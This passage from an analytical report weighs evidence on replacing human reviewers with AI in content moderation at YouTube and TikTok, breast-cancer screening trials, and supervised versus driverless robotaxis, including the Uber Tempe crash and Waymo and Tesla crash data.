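Appeals doubled mainly because removals nearly doubled. Uploaders appealed almost the same share of removals in both quarters, but they won twice as often in the second.

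Other things changed in those months too. People stuck at home may have uploaded different videos. YouTube put extra staff on appeals, and in June it changed how it counted appeals, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. The loss of reviewers also coincided with the decision to remove more videos, so the figures can't separate their effects. But the shortage of reviewers forced that decision. A fourfold rise in reinstatements in one quarter would be hard to explain without the shortage, and YouTube had expected more appeals because it knew its software was sometimes less accurate than people.

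That September, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing more reviewers back. YouTube could have continued without them. It probably reversed course partly because false removals harmed the video makers it depends on, who could complain, appeal or take their work elsewhere. Michigan's benefit claimants had no other unemployment agency, and the state took 22 months to stop.

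### What reinstatement rates miss

Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of video removals in the second quarter of 2020, so the true number of mistakes is very uncertain. If every uploader whose video was wrongly removed appealed and won, only 1.4% of removals were mistakes. If the appealed videos were typical of all removals, about half were mistakes, or more than five million videos. The true share is probably somewhere in between, because uploaders with a good case are more likely to appeal, but many of them don't.

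The doubling of the success rate is better evidence than either of those levels, provided that similar people appealed in both quarters. They may have differed somewhat, because during the pandemic YouTube stopped issuing strikes, which are penalties against a channel, for most videos it removed without human review. This gave some uploaders less reason to appeal.

Appeal numbers also depend on how easy it is to appeal. A platform could lower its count of successful appeals by making the form harder to find. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, failed to give users a lawful way to challenge moderation decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

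Reinstatements also don't measure the harmful videos that stayed up. YouTube's policy probably reduced their number. If one missed extremist video does as much harm as many mistaken removals (a large *k*, in the terms used for the pharmacist), total harm may have fallen even as mistaken removals rose. To find out, human reviewers would have to examine a random sample of the videos that the software left alone.

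### TikTok's cuts in Berlin and London

TikTok planned to cut 150 trust and safety jobs and 15 jobs in its live-streaming division in Berlin, where it had about 400 employees. AI or outside contractors would take over the work, according to Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that tracks restructuring. TikTok told Euronews (2025) that it was talking with the works council, the elected body that represents staff, about a proposal to consolidate the team "into fewer locations". The moderators went on strike in July 2025 with the slogan "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!", quoted in the European Federation of Journalists' *TikTok workers on strike to secure collective agreement*.

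German law gave them some control over the terms of the layoffs. An employer planning cuts on this scale negotiates with the works council over how to carry them out and over a social plan, which can include severance pay and retraining. These rules did not require TikTok to keep any human moderators.

The dismissals went ahead. Particle.news' *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set* reports that an arbitration committee approved severance of at least €17,000 each, with additions for long service, children and disability, and a bonus for anyone who agreed not to sue. The union, ver.di, had wanted a year's notice and up to three years' pay, but ended its campaign without a collective agreement.

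In London, TikTok announced on 22 August 2025 that it would cut hundreds of jobs, according to The Independent. A vote on union representation was planned for a week later. About 400 moderators had lost their jobs by Christmas, according to TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege 'Union Busting'* (2026). Some took the company to an employment tribunal, alleging unfair dismissal and breaches of trade union law. They asked for lost pay and their jobs back, according to *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London* (2025), a statement by Foxglove, a group campaigning for them. TikTok said it was reorganising to strengthen its safety work, partly through AI.

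Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reported in November 2026 that dismissed staff were still fighting the company. The dispute is about why TikTok made the cuts, so its outcome would not establish whether users were less safe.

A second claim came from four analysts who trained outsourced moderators and checked their work, according to Workplace Journal's *TikTok hit with second lawsuit over union member redundancies* (2026). Losing such analysts could matter more for feedback quality than losing the same number of ordinary moderators, because one analyst's corrections affect the labels that many contractors produce.

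The cuts have since reached TikTok's European headquarters in Dublin, where the company put 667 jobs at risk in July 2026 and planned to create 321 new ones, according to *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff* (The Irish Times, 2026). The staff at risk included people who write the moderation rules and experts on particular languages and countries, according to a union letter quoted in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026).

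### The companies' case for using fewer people

The best argument for automation is speed. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them automatically, according to Elton. Software can check a video before anybody watches it, while a moderator often sees it only after users have complained. TikTok (2026) told MPs in a letter that it removed about 2.8 million videos for misinformation in the last quarter of 2025, up from 1.3 million a year earlier. It removed 93% of them before anyone viewed them, up from 80.1%. TikTok has also been testing large language models as moderators and expects them to be faster and more accurate, according to its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report*.

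Automation can also spare people from a distressing job. Lynda Ouazar, a former London moderator, told Elton that she moderated content involving child sexual exploitation, rape, terrorism and self-harm. Foxglove says moderators often had as little as six seconds to decide on a video. Berlin's government considered filtering by well-trained AI an important way to reduce the psychological strain, and warned that monitoring workers and setting a time limit for each video make it worse. A rule that kept every moderator watching every video would therefore harm them. But TikTok sent some of the work to contractors, who now see the disturbing videos instead.

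TikTok has given less evidence that the cuts themselves improved safety. In November 2025 it told MPs that its analysis pointed to a "positive impact on user safety", but it did not share the data or risk assessment behind that claim, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025).

The speed figures can't supply the missing information because they cover only videos that TikTok found and removed, so a harmful video that nobody finds doesn't lower them. TikTok's letter also shows that rule-breaking videos fell over the year from 0.7% to 0.5% of everything published. If the percentage counts only videos that TikTok detected, the fall could mean that users posted less forbidden material or that TikTok caught a smaller share of it.

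### Whether errors rose as the moderators left

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish regular figures on their moderation, including staff numbers. TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, a fall of 41% (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*).

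TikTok's accuracy figures seem to have worsened over part of that period. *Our fifth transparency report on content moderation in Europe* (2025) gives an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, slightly up from 99.12% in the previous half-year. For the second half of 2025, TikTok said that later checks had found 97.6% of its automated decisions correct, according to Social Media Today. Taken at face value, these figures mean the error rate tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%, while TikTok was laying off moderators.

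That comparison is unreliable, though. The later report counted comments for the first time, as Global Dating Insights points out, and software may judge comments better or worse than videos. The 97.6% covers only automated decisions, while TikTok gave the 99.2% for its moderation systems in general. The timing also complicates the comparison, because the London redundancies were still under way for much of the second half of 2025. The 150 Berlin jobs equal less than 6% of the fall in the number of EU moderators since 2024, so even a real rise in errors could have come from earlier cuts.

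We therefore can't attribute any rise or fall in TikTok's error rate to the cuts. Accuracy was already high when the company employed more people, and the 2.4% might only reflect a different mix of content. But even small changes matter at TikTok's scale. The company removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. If 2.4% of those automated decisions were wrong, TikTok mistakenly removed about 2.3 million items in six months, not counting harmful content that stayed up.

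Comparing languages might give a clearer answer. Kroet found that by early 2024 TikTok had already cut the number of moderators working in English, French and German, while adding staff not assigned to any language. If errors then rose more in those languages than in others, and the software was the same throughout, the loss of moderators would be a likely cause.

Outsiders would need better data to check this. The Commission has also preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta give researchers too little access to public data, according to Slaughter and May. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has demanded moderation data from Meta, X and TikTok, and the three companies lost a court challenge to those demands, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

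## Breast screening: what happened when one of two readers was replaced

The MASAI trial in Sweden let AI take over part of the work of reading mammograms (breast X-rays) and, unlike the TikTok case, had a comparison group. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual two human readers or to a procedure in which most exams had one human reader and AI support. The AI-supported procedure found more cancers with about 44% fewer human readings. A radiologist still looked at every exam, so the trial tested removing only one of the two readers.

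### Why two people read each mammogram

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests. A binding national guideline requires it in Germany. The two German radiologists work independently, and if either suspects cancer, they discuss the case with a senior colleague (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Double reading is looser in the part of Sweden that ran the trial, where the second reader can see the first one's verdict.

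Double reading is a staffing minimum with a measurable benefit. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which covers 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark, the first reader alone caught 63.7% of cancers, while the full procedure with two readers caught 73.9% and was no worse at clearing healthy women. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, so a second radiologist reads nearly 2,300 exams for each extra cancer found.

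Health services want to relax the rule mainly because they are short of breast radiologists. Few jobs depend on the rule, and unlike TikTok's moderators, these readers lost a task but kept their jobs. Reading screening exams took up only about 9% of breast radiologists' working days in Norway in 2024, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, so cutting that work by 44% would free about 4% of their time. England is starting a £10 million trial of AI in screening with nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

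### The Swedish trial

Women who came for routine screening at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022 entered the trial unless they opted out, and only 172 opted out. In the control group, two radiologists read each exam without AI. In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara first scored each exam's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total.

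*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes what the radiologists saw. The risk score was visible from the start. The software could also mark suspicious spots on the riskier exams, but readers were told to turn these marks on only after looking for themselves. For the riskiest 1% of exams, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The same sixteen radiologists read exams from both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose the group, so a difference in staff is unlikely to explain the results.

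Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the earlier counts from Hernström and colleagues. The numbers of cancers found between screenings are calculated from the published rates.

| | AI, usually one reader | Two readers, no AI |
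|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | about 82 | about 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. They are a good check because they come to light whether or not the original readers notice a mistake. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the AI procedure met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. The trial did not establish that the procedure prevents interval cancers.

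The share of cancers found at screening was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, a statistically significant difference. It comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening in the AI group, since only about 11 fewer were found after screening. Random assignment should have given both groups a similar number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the extra 65 were probably cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening, and some may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman.

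Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and none were low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the type most likely to be harmless. Earlier detection is therefore the more likely explanation. Even if we assume all 65 were harmless and exclude them, the AI group's share is about 77%, which is no worse than with double reading.

The pattern reversed for invasive lobular cancers, of which screening found 31 with AI and 40 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, but if software does underrate a type of tumour, one reader is less likely than two to catch the error.

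### Why dropping the second reading cost so little

The AI assigned second readers to the exams most likely to show cancer. In interim results for the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues report one cancer for every 14 exams that scored 10, compared with one per 1,000 among exams with a single reader (36 cancers in 36,815 exams). In southern Denmark, double reading found 16% more cancers than the first reader alone. If that ratio held here, giving the single-reader exams a second reader would have found about six more cancers and required nearly 37,000 more readings. Even without those readings, screening found 41 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group.

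This is only a rough estimate, because MASAI had no group in which two radiologists read every exam with AI. The trial compared AI and fewer readings with double reading without AI, so it didn't measure how much restoring the second reader would improve AI-supported screening.

### Germany kept both readers, and Copenhagen's region did not

Germany's PRAIM study comes closer to isolating what AI adds when both readers stay. It covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every exam, and each could choose whether to use AI for that exam. The software labelled more than half of the exams "normal". Its "safety net" alerted radiologists if they had cleared an exam that the software rated highly suspicious. The safety net resembles one of the designs Green favours, because the alert came only after the radiologist had reached a verdict.

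The safety net displayed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but the other reader might have caught some of them. The number of cancers among the rejected alerts is not yet known.

PRAIM was not randomised, and letting radiologists choose which software to use caused a serious problem. Some used the AI viewer for exams labelled normal, then switched to their old software for the difficult ones. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis to give more weight to exams about equally likely to fall in either group. After this adjustment, AI was associated with 17.6% more cancers found and slightly fewer recalls. The raw figures are less favourable, with 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 6.0, and 44.5 recalls against 38.4. The adjustment is reasonable, but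 the result depends on it. The study team also included staff of Vara, the company that makes the software.

The Capital Region of Denmark went further and changed its routine practice. From November 2021, one senior radiologist read the exams that AI considered likely to be normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. About 70% of exams had a single reader, according to the Radiological Society of North America's report *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared women screened before and after the change.

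| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany | Capital Region, Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Randomised | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Before and after |
| Human readers with AI | One for about 92% of exams | Two | One for about 70% of exams |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) | 8.2 and 7.0 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, with AI and without | 21 and 19 | 37.4 and 38.3 (adjusted) | 24.6 and 30.9 |
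| Change in human readings | −44.2% | None, as both readers stayed | −33.5% |

The Danish increase in detection is weak evidence for AI because the time between screenings also increased. The typical gap since a woman's last screening was 845 days before the change and 993 days after it, which gave tumours 18% more time to develop, and detection also rose by 18%. But the longer gap doesn't explain why the share of small tumours went up, since it should have made tumours larger, or why false alarms fell by about a third. Follow-up was as short as 180 days, which was too short to count the cancers that readers missed.

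All three programmes found more cancers with AI, but only the Swedish result comes from a randomised trial. For a health service short of radiologists, that result is good evidence against requiring two human readers for every exam. A service with enough radiologists could follow Germany and add AI to double reading. That might be better still, but none of the three studies compared it with using AI and a single reader.

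### What radiologists do when the AI is wrong

The trial's success depended on radiologists who could disagree with the software, and an earlier experiment gives reason to worry about whether they would. In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

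| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is the catch rate, *d*. The false override rate, *o*, is 100% minus the middle column, or about 18–20% for each group. With 30% of suggestions wrong, a reader needs *d*/*o* above 2.3 to improve on the AI. The ratio was about 1.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 1.3 for the middle group and 2.6 for the very experienced, so only the very experienced did better than someone who accepted every suggestion.

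These numbers exaggerate the danger in a real clinic, where a wrong category often would not change the decision to recall. They also compare different mammograms, and those with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment on brain scans, avoids the second problem because its nine readers saw the same scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, but the pattern by experience is the same as in the mammogram results.

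Trust in AI can also change how sure people are of their answer without changing the answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of trainee radiologists reading mammograms, found that when the trainees revised only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

MASAI's radiologists were less easily swayed by the AI. In the interim results, the AI marked 490 exams as extra-high risk. The radiologists recalled 189 of those women, of whom 136 had cancer. Of the 354 flagged women in whom screening found no cancer, the radiologists cleared 301 (85%), although a few of these may have had cancers that appeared later. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years' could read alone. A single reader who was unsure could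 refer an exam to a meeting of two radiologists, and did so no more often than readers in the control group.

The researchers also tried to make use of automation bias by showing radiologists the risk score, so that the radiologists would be slower to flag a low-risk exam and slower to dismiss a high-risk one. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of the system's safety could lead to over-reliance over time. The trial could not easily detect this, because random assignment meant its radiologists still read about half the exams without AI. Radiologists in a clinic that always uses AI would not get that practice, and loss of skill is already a concern in colonoscopy.

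Dratsch told RSNA that one safeguard is to make users feel accountable for their own decisions. If so, a second reader could help by catching mistakes but hurt by giving the first reader someone to rely on.

### Exams that no radiologist reads

In the interim results, MASAI's single readers found only six cancers among the 30,464 exams with scores from 1 to 7. At the 50 exams an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 100 hours of reading per cancer found, which makes it attractive to leave such exams to the software.

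In PRAIM, radiologists read the 154,891 exams in the AI group that the software labelled normal, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. That is about 94 unnecessary recalls for each cancer, so reading these exams reduces total harm only if *k* from the pharmacist example, here the harm of a missed cancer relative to an unnecessary recall, is more than 94. It may well be, because a missed cancer can be fatal and only 82 of the recalled women had a biopsy. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the exams labelled normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower.

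A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this approach on 31,301 women, using the same version of Transpara as MASAI. Allegretto explains in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that AI alone cleared the low-risk exams, and two radiologists with AI support read the others. Compared with ordinary double reading, this cut radiologists' work by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, according to the 2026 abstract on cancer.fr. But recalls rose by 14.8%, so the AI strategy failed the trial's test of being no worse than double reading on that measure. It led to roughly 220 more recalls and found 31 more cancers.

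An earlier Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, replaced both initial readers. AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, within the margin for counting as no worse, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review. One radiologist with AI found 104% as many.

In all three studies, radiologists also read the exams that the AI-only strategy would have left to software, and the researchers worked out what would have happened without those readings. The results are encouraging about the software tested, but they can't show what would happen if it became less accurate after an update or a change of X-ray machine. With no radiologist reading the low-risk exams, the first sign of a drop in accuracy might be a rise in interval cancers, which MASAI needed two years of follow-up to count.

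## Robotaxis with and without a person on board

A radiologist who doubts the software can look at the mammogram again or ask a colleague, but someone supervising a self-driving car has a few seconds at most to react, often after hours in which nothing went wrong. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a paid operator sat at the wheel. By June 2026, Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel and with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Unions still want laws that keep a person in the vehicle. Whether that person would make it safer depends heavily on what they can do.

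### Who can act in the last few seconds

A safety driver sits in the driver's seat and can brake or steer immediately. At 45 mph a car covers 66 feet every second, so this works only if the driver is already watching the road.

A monitor in the passenger seat has the same view as one in the driver's seat but no wheel or pedals, and can at most tell the car to stop. Tesla moved its supervisors to the passenger seat when it launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’*.

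People can also help remotely, either by advising the software (remote assistance) or by steering, braking and accelerating themselves (remote driving). Neither helps much when a pedestrian steps into the road, because the remote worker usually gets involved after the car has stopped and the software cannot work out how to continue. According to TechCrunch's *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026), Tesla told US lawmakers that its remote operators may drive a car only below 10 mph, to move it out of an awkward position.

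When a robotaxi has no operator on board, the software has to handle an emergency alone. Tesla's Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, has no permanent steering wheel or brake pedal, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. A passenger who saw a crash coming could not take over.

### The crash in Tempe

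Uber used to test its cars with two people inside. One sat at the wheel, ready to take over, and the other sat beside them with a laptop, following the car's path and noting anything unusual. In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person. It had installed a tablet that simplified the note-taking, and using one operator per car let it put more cars on the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes the change and the crash five months later in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

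Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies the object as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
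| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path.

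Uber had deliberately limited the car's emergency braking. Its engineers worried about false alarms, so when the software detected an emergency, it waited a second before braking, to check the hazard or let the operator take over. It didn't warn the operator when this delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, the software would only slow the car gently, even though hitting someone at a lower speed does less harm.

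The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

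That left the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, as the main safeguard. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

Uber could have found this out from the camera that recorded operators inside the car, but managers seldom checked the footage unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in late 2017.

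A second operator might not have seen Herzberg either, because that person's main task was on a laptop. But Vasquez would have found it much harder to stream a show for 39 minutes with a colleague in the next seat. The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the first and taken away a layer of protection.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two operators and added a camera system that chimed and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also fixed the software. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the September 2018 version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time without the operator's help. The crash is evidence for both better supervision and better software, because either could have prevented the death.

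### Who took the blame

Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which Khan applies to workers who must review AI decisions, comes from a study of accidents like this one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who are blamed for the failures of a system they had only limited control over. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation and harms the operator.

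In 2019 Arizona prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, as Smart Cities Dive reported. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had real control, because she could have stopped the car, and she chose to watch a show at the wheel. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, which the tablet's records contradict. But Uber chose to delay the braking, remove the second operator and review little of the camera footage. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect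 of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that sets in when people supervise a machine that usually works.

Criminal punishment fell only on the operator, who had the least influence over the car's design. A company that expects the same after its next crash has less reason to design an operator's job that a person can do well.

### Waymo's record without a driver

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the five areas where it has driven most: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. These are its results through June 2026.

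| Crashes per million miles | Waymo, no driver | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The first row counts a crash if anyone involved, inside or outside the car, reported even a minor injury. The last row counts only crashes in which the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. All three rows include crashes that were another driver's fault. Over the whole distance, Waymo had about three crashes in the most serious category, where the benchmark predicts about 58. It had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, where the benchmark predicts 93.

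The benchmark comes from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same places, excluding freeways, and Waymo adjusts it for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo also raises the benchmark for crashes causing any injury, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that increase, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the benchmark.

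Waymo does the analysis itself, though it publishes the crash reports it uses so that others can check them. A case may also be missing from the serious category if Waymo could not get the police report in time. In February, Fortune (2026) reported an argument by David Zipper of MIT that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. This may still be true for crashes of every kind, including scrapes that nobody reports, but the gap in injuries is too large for the known flaws in the data to explain easily.

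The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk ones. Professional taxi drivers may do better, and they are the people that a driverless taxi replaces.

Waymo's figures also show how hard a safety driver's job would be. At 0.67 per million miles, an injury crash happens about once every 1.5 million miles. Someone who supervised a Waymo for 2,000 hours a year at an average of 15 mph would go about 50 years between injury crashes. Close calls would be more frequent, but the supervisor could do little about many of the crashes, such as those in which another driver rear-ends the car. By the break-even condition from the pharmacy example, the supervisor would do more good than harm only if they very rarely grabbed the wheel when they shouldn't.

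### Tesla's crashes with and without monitors

Tesla has run robotaxis with and without a monitor on board, but its figures are much harder to use. It started removing monitors on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counted 43 crashes in Tesla's reports to NHTSA since July 2025, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. The newsletter's author is a critic of Tesla, and the mileage figures below are estimates from outside the company.

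| | With a monitor | Nobody supervising on board |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 14 by February 2026 | 24 by September 2026 |
| Miles | About 800,000 | Nearly 2 million |
| Miles per crash | About 57,000 | About 80,000 |

The first column uses the 14 crashes reported in Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) and a mileage estimate by Electrek, an electric-car news site. Fortune also cited the estimate. On these numbers, the cars crashed less often without a monitor. Tesla had months to improve its software before it removed the monitors, so the difference doesn't show that monitors cause crashes. The estimate also covers only paid miles, so the cars may have driven further with monitors than the table shows.

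Whether the crash rate has risen or fallen since then is also disputed. Motorhead argues that driverless crashes have grown faster than mileage, citing a rise from three a month between May and July to nine in August. In July, Tesla said its unsupervised cars had driven just over 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). But if that figure and Motorhead's total are both right, the cars drove about 1.6 million miles in roughly the next ten weeks, and their crash rate fell from one per 42,000 miles to less than one per 100,000.

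The term "crash" in these reports also covers a wide range of events. In both of the driverless crashes that Tesla reported for June 2026, another driver hit a stationary Tesla, according to EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026). In one Dallas report that mentions hospitalisation, a car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later said they had sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

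More serious cases can lack basic details. The Cybercab had eight reported crashes by November 2026, four driverless and four in versions with a steering wheel and a human supervisor, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. One was a collision with a passenger car at 53 mph in Florida, for which Tesla listed the injuries as "unknown". We can't judge the effect of supervision from these counts without knowing how many miles each group drove. Until May 2026, Tesla also withheld its descriptions of every crash as confidential business information, the only robotaxi operator to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

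Those descriptions revealed that people had caused some of the crashes. In July 2025 a monitor asked for help because the car would not move. A remote operator took over, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another remote operator, also responding to a monitor's request, drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph, according to Electrek (2026). Motorhead has since counted five crashes of this kind, and none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and its rival Zoox. These cases show that a remote driver can make things worse, but not how often, because a takeover that goes well produces no crash report.

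### Why the companies' figures can't settle it

Comparing Waymo's record with Tesla's cannot show whether the monitors make the cars safer or less safe, because the companies differ in too many other ways. Waymo's cars use lidar, which measures distance with laser light, while Tesla relies on cameras. The companies also drive in different places. Waymo's injury rates cannot be compared with Tesla's total of all reported crashes, because reported crashes can be very minor. In 41% of Waymo's own reported collisions, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. At Waymo's injury rate, Tesla's two million driverless miles would produce only one or two injury crashes, too few to tell the companies apart.

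The timing of supervision also biases the comparison. Companies use monitors while a system is immature and remove them when they think it is ready, so monitored cars will tend to have worse software. Crash figures also leave out the crashes that monitors prevent. Even if monitors on an early system prevent nine crashes out of ten, its cars may still crash more often than cars running a later system with nobody on board.

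Assigning monitors to cars at random would avoid these problems, but the trial would have to be very large with cars as safe as Waymo's. By a standard calculation, each group would need to drive about 70 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting that monitors halve injury crashes. At 15 mph, the monitored group alone would need almost five million hours of paid supervision. A cheaper method is to record every time a monitor takes over and simulate what the car would have done otherwise, much as Uber replayed the Tempe crash. The results would depend on the quality of the simulation, but regulators could at least ask for records of takeovers as well as crashes.

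### Laws that keep a person in the vehicle

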